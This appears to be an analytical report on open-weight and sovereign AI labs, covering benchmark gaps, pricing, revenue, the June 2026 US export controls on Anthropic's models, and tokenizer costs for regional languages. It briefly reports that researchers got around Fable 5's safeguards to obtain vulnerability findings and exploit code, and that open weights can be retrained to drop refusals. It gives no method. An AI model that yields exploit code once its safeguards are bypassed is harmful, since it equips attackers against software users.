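CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the set-up. It then tested V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Outsiders could not have trained on two of these, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. The first is a restricted set of visual puzzles, and the second is CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in a different language.

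To turn many scores into one, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In this simple version, a hard task earns a model no more credit than an easy one from the same benchmark, and each of the five fields counts equally. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

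The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement with DeepSeek:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, restricted visual puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, private programming test | 78% | 60% | 44% |
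| CTF-Archive-Diamond, security challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On well-known public tests, V4 Pro is level with the leaders or slightly behind. A test can no longer separate good models when they all score over 90%. Developers also tune their models to famous benchmarks, and some of the questions may slip into the training text. V4 Pro fell far behind on the tests DeepSeek's report had left out, especially the private ones. DeepSeek was free to choose what it reported, while CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand and could not drop results it disliked.

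CAISI has its own leanings, as an American agency measuring a Chinese rival with tests it partly built. Its estimate also depends on how the five fields are weighted, because the lag is close to nothing in contest mathematics but long in cybersecurity. Still, the private tests are the best evidence available on how V4 Pro handles work it has never seen, so eight months is a better guide for a buyer than two.

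DeepSeek has since improved its models. By 31 July, its small V4 Flash scored six points higher than the V4 Pro that CAISI had tested, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Is the gap closing?

The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one changes sharply from month to month. Each row below compares the two on a single version of the Intelligence Index.

| 2026 | Version | Best open | Best closed | Difference |
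|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.0 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| June | 4.1 | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| July | 4.1 | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| October | 4.3 | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The June figure for closed models leaves out Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 but was unavailable at the time, as Artificial Analysis noted. Including it makes the gap 16 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed most of that gap when it launched a month later. June and July are the only two rows on the same version, and they differ because of one model from one company. The October row counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open because Moonshot had promised to release its weights. By then Moonshot had passed GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had shared first place on version 4.3 in September, according to an Artificial Analysis post carried by The Code.

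On this measure, the gap narrowed between June and October. CAISI estimated the gap in months and found it roughly constant, with the American frontier tending to lead the Chinese one by about eight months over the whole period it studied. But that period ended before Kimi K3, and a repeat of the test might well give a shorter lag.

The gap between open and closed models tends to widen again on new tests. In August GLM-5.3 was a few points behind the closed leaders, but in November it scored half as much as Fable 5.2. This partly reflects Anthropic's progress, since Fable 5.2 is about three months newer. The harder version 5 probably also contributed, for the same reason that V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's private tests. A version 5 comparison with K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, would be fairer to the open models, because that model was well ahead of GLM-5.3.

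The best Chinese open models appear to stay two to eight months behind the frontier, closer to two on established tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar work. Mistral is further behind. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss whatever the leading labs are already using internally.

### Earning money from free weights

A lab that gives away its weights can still charge for running them. Most developers don't own machines with two terabytes of fast memory, so they pay by the token to use someone else's. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. A lab can also be the only seller for a while before it releases the weights. Moonshot started selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It offers a faster version at about twice the price.

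Companies that run an open-weight model themselves may pay the lab that built it for help, because the lab knows the model best. They need engineers to install it, connect it to internal systems and train it further on private documents. Mistral sells its training environment to customers under the name Forge.

Licences are the third source of income. Anyone may download, change and use Large 4 commercially without paying, but Maier points out that a company offering the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Z.ai has moved in the same direction. Epoch AI classed the weights of GLM-5.2 as unrestricted in June, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August under its own licence, which limits commercial use.

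The revenue so far is small. Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025. Its listing prospectus attributes about 85% of that to models installed on customers' own systems, and its cloud business made roughly no gross profit. MiniMax earned about 70% of its $53 million over nine months from consumer products, such as its companion app Talkie. These products would bring in much the same money if the underlying models were closed. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April 2026, about 0.2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning by August.

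DeepSeek has not published its revenue. The closest figure it has released is a calculation of what it could have earned on one day in early 2025. Serving its models that day cost $87,072 and would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid the full price of R1. At that rate, annual revenue would be $205 million. DeepSeek added that its real income was far lower because its app was free and much of the paid use was discounted.

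To recover the $70 million to $280 million that it probably spent on computing for Large 4, Mistral would have to sell between 133 trillion and 533 trillion tokens. This assumes that customers send three input tokens for each output token and that half of the price remains after the cost of serving them, which leaves Mistral about $0.53 per million tokens. Mistral may not have long to sell that many. Moonshot replaced K3 as its best model after 14 weeks, and to recover its costs in that time, Mistral would need to sell at least 1.3 trillion tokens a day. Work for individual companies is a more promising way to recover the cost.

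### When others host the model for less

A company that hosts another lab's open-weight model pays nothing towards the research and can set its price just above the cost of running the model. Twenty-four providers offer GLM-5.3, and 11 offer Kimi K3. If a buyer can get the same model from a large cloud company with cheaper chips and better service, the lab that made it has few ways to keep that buyer.

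The labs have some defences. A service that stores the repeated parts of a conversation avoids processing them again, and DeepSeek passes on more of that saving than most, discounting stored input by about 98% where others usually give 90%. Licences like Mistral's should work against well-known cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and can be sued, but they will work less well against small hosts in distant jurisdictions. A licence that restricts hosting also limits how widely the model is used, and wide use was much of the reason for opening it.

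Closed labs may be the more dangerous competitors on price. Artificial Analysis found that in April, open models were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed ones at between half and a sixth of the price. By mid-July, three cheap American models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5, cost between $0.21 and $0.31 for an average task on its index, no more than GLM-5.2. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%. V4 Flash still cost about 60% less per task than Luna, but the larger V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August cost more than Luna, which was nearly as capable, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

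CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model of similar ability and price, counting only tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A low price per token saves little if the model needs more tokens to finish a task.

The followers have started to charge more. Moonshot raised its output price from $4 per million tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3, Artificial Analysis reported. Per task, K3 was only about 10% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher. K3.1 Pro costs $10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for V4 Flash in the summer, when Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described it as close to Claude Opus 4.8 in coding. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs.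 Grok 4.5 (high)* lists its successor, V4.1 Flash, at $1.20.

The higher prices suggest that some customers now choose these models for their quality, which is good for the labs. But higher prices also leave more room for outside hosts to undercut the labs.

### When the leaders restrict access

A lab that learns from a closed model depends on being able to query it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the figures do not show how much the three labs' models improved as a result. But if the numbers are roughly right, the labs thought access to Claude was worth considerable effort.

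The leaders can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts, checking who their customers are, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model in 2024. They can also delay selling their best models or sell them only to vetted customers. That would hurt followers most, because it would remove even the public evidence of what is possible.

Better blocking of distillation would probably slow the followers but not stop them. They can learn from one another's open weights, which provide the full probabilities that a closed service hides. They are also getting better at training without a teacher model. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai built automatic graders for programming tasks and kept a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. With enough reliable graders, a lab can rely on reinforcement learning, though it must spend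 compute on trial and error that distillation would have avoided.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the three Chinese labs would lose the most from a crackdown by the leading labs. Mistral sells to banks and governments, so being caught breaking a supplier's terms would be very damaging, and it stresses the "clear lineage" of Large 4. That caution may partly explain why it trails the Chinese labs, but it also means Mistral would lose less from a crackdown.

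### When the open labs close their best models

Releasing open weights is most useful to a lab that is behind. Few people would pay for the tenth-best model in the world through an unfamiliar company's service, but many will try it for free, and some of them become customers. As the model gets closer to the frontier, the lab gives up more revenue by releasing it for free, because it could charge frontier prices.

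In 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, but continued to release smaller ones. Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3. Mistral has since released the weights of its flagship, and Alibaba has promised to release those of Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. With so many strong open models available, a lab that withheld the weights of a model slightly worse than Kimi K3 would lose users to Moonshot.

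That pressure depends on at least one strong lab continuing to release its weights, and it now depends heavily on Moonshot. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model in the world once its weights were released. If Moonshot kept a later model closed, other labs would have less reason to release their own weights.

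Safety is another reason to hold back weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply. As open models get better at finding software flaws, labs and their governments will find it harder to justify releasing weights unconditionally.

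Customers who have already downloaded a model would feel the loss more slowly. At the present pace, a model that was two to eight months behind the frontier at release will be more than a year behind by the following summer, and those customers will need someone to release a newer one.

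## Selling control to companies and governments

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the lab or the lab's government later decides. Many companies and ministries lack the engineers to do this alone, so Mistral and Cohere sell them finished systems that the customers can control. These labs can do without the best model in the world as long as they have customers who will accept a weaker one in return for control.

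### What the customer controls

Mistral distinguishes four layers of control: data, models, computing and the finished systems. A customer can have some of them without the others, and each one protects against a different problem.

An ordinary AI service sends every question and attached document to the vendor's machines, where the model has to process it in readable form. If a customer runs the model on its own servers, the questions, documents and answers never leave its network. A hospital may need this to comply with privacy rules, and a manufacturer may want it to protect its designs.

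A customer that holds a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to worry that the vendor will switch the model off remotely, but it also needs a licence that lasts. Anyone may keep using Mistral Large 4 under its open licence, while a company that has leased a closed model may lose the legal right to run it when the contract ends, even if it still has the files.

The laws that apply to a data centre depend on who runs it as well as where it is. A data centre in Frankfurt has to obey German law, but if an American company runs it, American law applies too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that the company controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never reach those authorities without France's consent.

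The right to inspect and modify a system is mainly useful for testing it, because nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its billions of parameters. A bank that controls its own copy can freeze one version, log everything the model does and run the same test cases every month, whereas the vendor of a hosted service can change the model between tests. The bank can also retrain its copy whenever it wants.

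Control can be expensive for a company that uses the model lightly. Large 4 is 2.1 terabytes, so it needs about two servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. At $3 to $5 per chip-hour, running them all year costs $420,000 to $700,000. Mistral's hosted service costs about $1.05 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. The company would have to process 400 billion to 670 billion tokens a year before its own servers became cheaper than the hosted service. At a company with 5,000 employees, that is at least 320,000 tokens per person per working day, which is far more than a few chatbot questions would use but plausible for people who work with coding agents.

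### From contract to running system

Smaller models lower that cost. Command A, which Cohere released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and is designed to run on two chips. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 111 gigabytes, so two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the weights and the text the model is working on.

In January 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada and Cohere agreed to develop a banking version of North, Cohere's system for building AI agents. By August Cohere had rolled out customised versions of North for the bank, the telecoms company Bell and Saudi Arabia's STC, according to The Logic.

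A project of this kind usually starts with an agreement on where the system will run and which data it may use. Engineers install the weights and the serving software on the customer's machines, then connect them to its document stores and internal applications. The system has to respect existing access rights, so that a bank's branch employee who asks about a merger doesn't get an answer drawn from the deal team's files. The customer then tests the system on past cases, and the engineers correct its mistakes by improving the document search or training the model further. After a pilot with a small group, the customer opens the system to more staff. Somebody still has to monitor it and repeat the tests whenever a new version arrives.

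Much of this work would be the same with any model. A lab that does it well can win a contract even if its model is some months behind the frontier.

### The June 2026 export controls

Until last summer, few executives believed that Washington would cut off an American AI service. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

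On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

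The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before used these powers to control access to a running model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

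The government began relaxing the controls on 26 June, when it allowed "certain trusted partners", all of them American, to use Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use and work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, computing power for research and staff to help with testing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests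 more often. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms Anthropic had settled with the American government.

The Commerce Department can restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Switching to another American lab would not remove the risk. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

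Anthropic's own tests also supported the case for open weights. They showed that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. A company already running Kimi K2.7 on its own servers could have kept using it throughout June.

### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the cut-off. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, accepted that powerful models might need controls but objected to discrimination against trusted partners, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reported. He also led talks on giving trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

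So the allies' most immediate demand was to regain access to the American models. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days. On 1 July the Commission still wanted access and was looking forward to more talks with Anthropic. In late June the EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

Governments may still pay for an alternative while using the American product. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny access to its GPS signal in a crisis, and that was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison supports Mistral's and Cohere's case that demand for control can outlast a single crisis. But a navigation satellite stays useful for many years,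 while a model may need replacing within a year, so governments would have to keep paying for new models.

### Did buyers change suppliers?

Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" after the cut-off, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. These were enquiries, which can take many months to become contracts. *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of British businesses said in September that fears about AI made them want more control over their data, which is also a statement of intent.

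Large companies provided better evidence when they described what they were already using. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they combined American, Chinese and European models. Siemens uses DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, among others. Renault uses DeepSeek and works with Google, Microsoft and Mistral. "You need flexibility," Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' digital industries business, told Reuters. These companies had spread their risk before the cut-off, so it can't have been the original cause. Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers* describes the restrictions as speeding up a shift that had already begun.

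That shift doesn't necessarily help the European labs. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own infrastructure to buying a painting in China and taking it home, because the model sends no data back. Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, acknowledged that Chinese labs now dominate open models. A company with good engineers can get control by downloading one of those models, without paying Mistral or Cohere.

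Many buyers also had other priorities. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work at home, but 43% of respondents put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reported both figures shortly after the cut-off. Because CUDO sells computing capacity and has an interest in the subject, the 43% figure is more convincing than the 46% figure.

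Anthropic's revenue kept growing after June, which does not suggest that customers left in large numbers. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the cut-off may have contributed, but so may price cuts and a shortage of computing capacity. Worldwide revenue also can't show whether some European customers left.

The episode was a mild test of how much buyers would pay for control. The two models had been out for only three days when the order arrived, so few companies could have come to depend on them. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, before a large company could normally choose and install a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski note that some businesses did lose a model in the middle of their work. The most likely effect is that more companies now keep a second supplier ready. Companies might well respond very differently if they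 lost models they had used for a year and the cut-off lasted six months.

### Revenue so far

Mistral and Cohere were both growing quickly before June:

| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue | $400 million, January 2026 | $240 million, 2025 |
| Growth over the previous year | 20-fold | 287%, or nearly fourfold |
| Customers | More than 125 large companies, September 2026 | Include Royal Bank of Canada, Bell and STC |
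| Main products | Open-weight models, custom training, private deployment, computing capacity | Command models, North for AI agents, Parse for documents |

The revenue and growth figures come from Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February that the company was on course to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Mistral would have to add $600 million in a year, compared with $380 million the year before, although its revenue would grow 2.5-fold rather than 20-fold. Its September funding announcement did not include a revenue figure.

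Deutscher describes Cohere's $240 million as revenue for the year, while Sacra treats it as annual recurring revenue. The difference is large for a company growing this fast. If Cohere's recurring revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $62 million to $240 million during 2025, its revenue for the year would have been only about $130 million.

The American leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, together added about $75 billion in annualised revenue between the start of 2026 and August. At that pace, they took a little over a day to add as much revenue as Mistral had added in a year. They are also growing in Mistral's home market. Anthropic said in June that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. It reportedly had over 300,000 business customers worldwide, though many of them must be far smaller than the companies Mistral counts as customers.

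Margins probably differ less than revenue between companies that sell control and those that sell the strongest models. Cohere told Reuters in May 2025 that private deployments made up about 85% of its business, with margins of around 80%, which are possible because the customer usually pays for the chips. Z.ai's gross margin on models installed at customers' sites was about 59% in the first half of 2025, according to its listing prospectus, which is a firmer source. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If 60% of that went to R&D, serving customers took about 23% of revenue and left 77% before staff and other costs. Selling control therefore doesn't seem to earn a much better margin than selling the strongest models, and Cohere and Mistral have far less revenue to spend on research.

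### Contracts with governments

Governments could provide the steady income these labs need, but many of their announcements are not firm orders. France has gone furthest. In January 2026 its Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and related public bodies use Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. The agreement sets the terms on which these bodies can place orders, so its value to Mistral depends on how much they order.

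In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration, with a binding agreement planned for mid-2026. Aleph Alpha had already worked with the German state of Baden-Württemberg on F13, an assistant that helps civil servants write and summarise texts.

Canada signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August 2025 to look for uses of Cohere's models in the public service. The federal government has since agreed to invest in the company. The investment pays for research and shows political support, but it isn't evidence that Canadian officials want to use Cohere's products. If government departments don't buy them, Cohere will have to justify its valuation with sales to banks and other companies.

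### Where a weaker model is enough

A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts or search its internal rules doesn't need the best one in the world. Once the model is accurate enough, the bank gains little from a stronger one and may care more about where its documents go. In programming or research, a better model can finish jobs that a weaker one can't, so the buyer notices the difference.

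Cyber defence is the hardest case, because the customer needs both control and capability. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them. Still, the gap helps explain why the EU kept asking for Mythos even though open models were freely available.

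Many companies will probably split their work, sending sensitive documents to a model they control and the rest to the strongest model they can rent. Mistral and Cohere would then compete for only part of each customer's budget, and that part may shrink if most spending goes to agents that need frontier models.

The labs accept some of this. A.J. Bhadelia, who heads government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could: "We'll build around what we can't." At the G7 meeting, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that democracies should also produce "the second most capable AI", since China would otherwise be the main alternative to the United States. That is a good argument for public support, but it gives a company little reason to pay for the second most capable coding agent.

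### Work that grows with staff

Installing a model at a customer's site takes staff time. If each new customer needs five engineers for six months, 125 new customers would need more than 300 engineers for a year, which would cost about $94 million at an assumed $300,000 per engineer. A lab that sells access over the internet can add the same number of customers with far fewer new staff, but it has to pay for more computing.

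Cohere had about 450 employees in August 2025, so an expansion of that size would have changed the whole company. Aleph Alpha followed the same path and, according to Sacra, retreated from building foundation models to consulting after failing to keep up. It still had work from customers, but it no longer competed with the labs whose models were improving fastest.

Mistral and Cohere can limit the problem by turning repeated work into products. Cohere's North gives each customer the same basic system for agents, and Mistral's Forge lets customers do more of the training themselves. Consulting firms can also handle installations for a share of the income. Such products make the business easier to expand, but also easier for a larger software company to copy.

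### American firms sell sovereignty too

American technology companies have responded by offering some of the same layers. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with separate German companies to run it. Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, both owned by European companies, operate clouds that run Microsoft's technology. In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP announced a service for the German public sector that uses Delos. OpenAI also has data centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, which Chatham House describes as part of a wider American preference for deals with individual countries.

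These offers can keep data in Europe and put local staff in charge of the machines, but they don't necessarily protect access to the model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too. The order covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, so renting the model in a European data centre would not have preserved access.

Google comes closer to what Mistral sells by offering its Gemini models on machines in the customer's own building, with no internet connection. Such a system could keep working after an order like the one in June, at least until it needed an update or a new licence. The customer still doesn't get the right to move the weights elsewhere or alter them freely. Many buyers may not care, especially if they already use Google's other products and Gemini does the job better.

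Mistral offers open weights, its own computing capacity and the software that customers use. It calls itself the only AI company in the world to offer all three, but Alibaba also runs a cloud business and releases open models. Customers who buy everything from Mistral become dependent on one supplier. Open weights reduce that risk because a dissatisfied customer can move the model to another host, although the customer would have to rebuild some of the software around it.

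### American chips under European models

Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and most customers who run it themselves will use Nvidia chips too. The United States therefore has some power over even the most independent of these systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given eighteen close allies easy access to advanced chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal powers behind it remain.

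Losing access to new chips is less sudden than losing a hosted model, because machines a customer already owns would keep running and the customer would have months or years to find replacements. Mistral and Cohere can therefore fairly say they protect customers against the kind of cut-off that happened in June. A long ban on chip exports would hurt the labs sooner than it hurt their customers, because the labs need new chips to train the models their customers expect next.

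## Building for regional languages and narrow tasks

Mistral and Cohere sell control partly because they can't offer the strongest general model. Sarvam in India has tried to beat general models at Indian languages, and DeepL in Germany has tried to beat them at translation. A narrow model costs far less to build than a frontier model, but customers have a reason to pay for it only while it does the job better than general models.

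### Why general models do worse in some languages

General models learn mostly from English because most of the available text is in English. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains over 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion Hindi words, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a study by Nvidia and the research group AI4Bharat. That is about 1,250 times as much text in English as in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

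A strong model can make up for much of this, because the arithmetic it learns in English also helps it in Bengali. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) rechecked a test of school mathematics and traced many apparent failures to translation errors in the questions and to software that misread correct answers. With both problems fixed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.6% in English, 98.8% in Bengali and 99.2% in Swahili. Smaller models lose more accuracy when the language changes. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English but 79.6% in Swahili.

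Local knowledge doesn't carry over in the same way, because English text may never mention a regional poet or a state's land rules. When Nvidia and AI4Bharat tested ten open models in Indian languages, the best scored over 97% on a mathematics test, but none scored above 67 out of 100 on IndicQuest-v2, which tests factual knowledge about India.

### The token penalty

Users of these languages also pay more for the same text because it takes more tokens. Before training a model, a lab builds a tokenizer from sample text. The tokenizer gives common strings of characters their own tokens and splits rare ones into several. If most of the sample text is English, an English word usually becomes one token and a Hindi word becomes several.

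Suppose a passage takes 10 tokens in English and 25 in another language. A service that charges by the token costs 2.5 times as much for the passage in that language, and a model takes about 2.5 times as long to write it. The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, also holds less, so 128,000 tokens in that language carry only as much content as 51,200 tokens in English.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured how many more tokens other languages need than English by counting the tokens in about 2,000 English news sentences and their professional translations. A figure of 2 in this table means twice as many tokens as in English.

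| Language | OpenAI, GPT-5 family | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Google Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

A document that takes 10,000 tokens in English takes about 29,000 in Hindi on DeepSeek V4, so a 128,000-token window holds only as much Hindi text as would fit in 44,000 tokens in English. The extra tokens can also cancel out a low price. If DeepSeek charged half as much per token as OpenAI, it would be only about 10% cheaper for Hindi, because it uses more tokens than OpenAI for the same text.

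The difference grows in long conversations, because many agents resend the whole history at every step. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a conversation in French passed that limit at the 29th turn, while the same conversation in English passed it at the 41st. In between, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

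Some African languages fare much worse. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that Amharic takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times as many on Gemma 4's. Amharic usually needs fewer words than English to say the same thing, so the difference in tokens for a whole document is probably somewhat smaller.

Large labs can reduce the penalty. Serval trained several small tokenizers that differed only in how much French their sample text contained. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French penalty from about 1.8 to 1.17, and further increases helped little. OpenAI has already made some progress by enlarging its vocabulary. Somide's figure for Yoruba fell from 2.55 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.85 with GPT-5's. A better tokenizer is a weak basis for a regional lab's business because a competitor can build one for its next model.

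Companies that run open models on their own machines may still find them inefficient for regional languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports that Bengali text takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with those of two open-weight families, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school that downloads one of these models to avoid usage fees therefore needs much more computation per page of Bengali than per page of English.

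### Two ways to build a regional model

A lab can train a regional model from scratch, with its own tokenizer and mix of languages, or continue training an existing open-weight model on regional text. The estimates below assume six operations per parameter per token, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Method | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost of the run |
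|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland, 2025 | From scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Sarvam-1, India, 2024 | From scratch | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 33,000 | $67,000 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION, Singapore, 2025 | Continued from Alibaba's Qwen3 | 32 billion | 100 billion | 13,000 | $27,000 |

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, and AI Singapore, a research programme, built SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. The figures for Sarvam-1 come from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model. All the estimates exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

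Continued training is cheap because the base model can already reason, write code and follow an argument. The lab adds regional text and usually includes some English so that the model doesn't lose those skills. The choice of base is important because the lab has to accept its licence and much of its tokenizer. For example, Hindi text takes 3.4 times as many tokens on Qwen3 as on Gemma 3.

Adding tokens afterwards helps only a little. Serval added more than 24,000 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary and cut the French penalty from 1.56 to 1.43. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose a smaller change, giving a single token to each character that now takes several. When they tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its internal representation of a text often stayed similar. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that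 a larger model's answers would be as good.

Both methods need more text than many languages have, so labs increasingly translate English text by machine. For twelve of the larger Indian languages, Nvidia and AI4Bharat had Gemma 4 translate English documents, grade the translations and rewrite those it rejected. The final collection covers about 95% of the English material.
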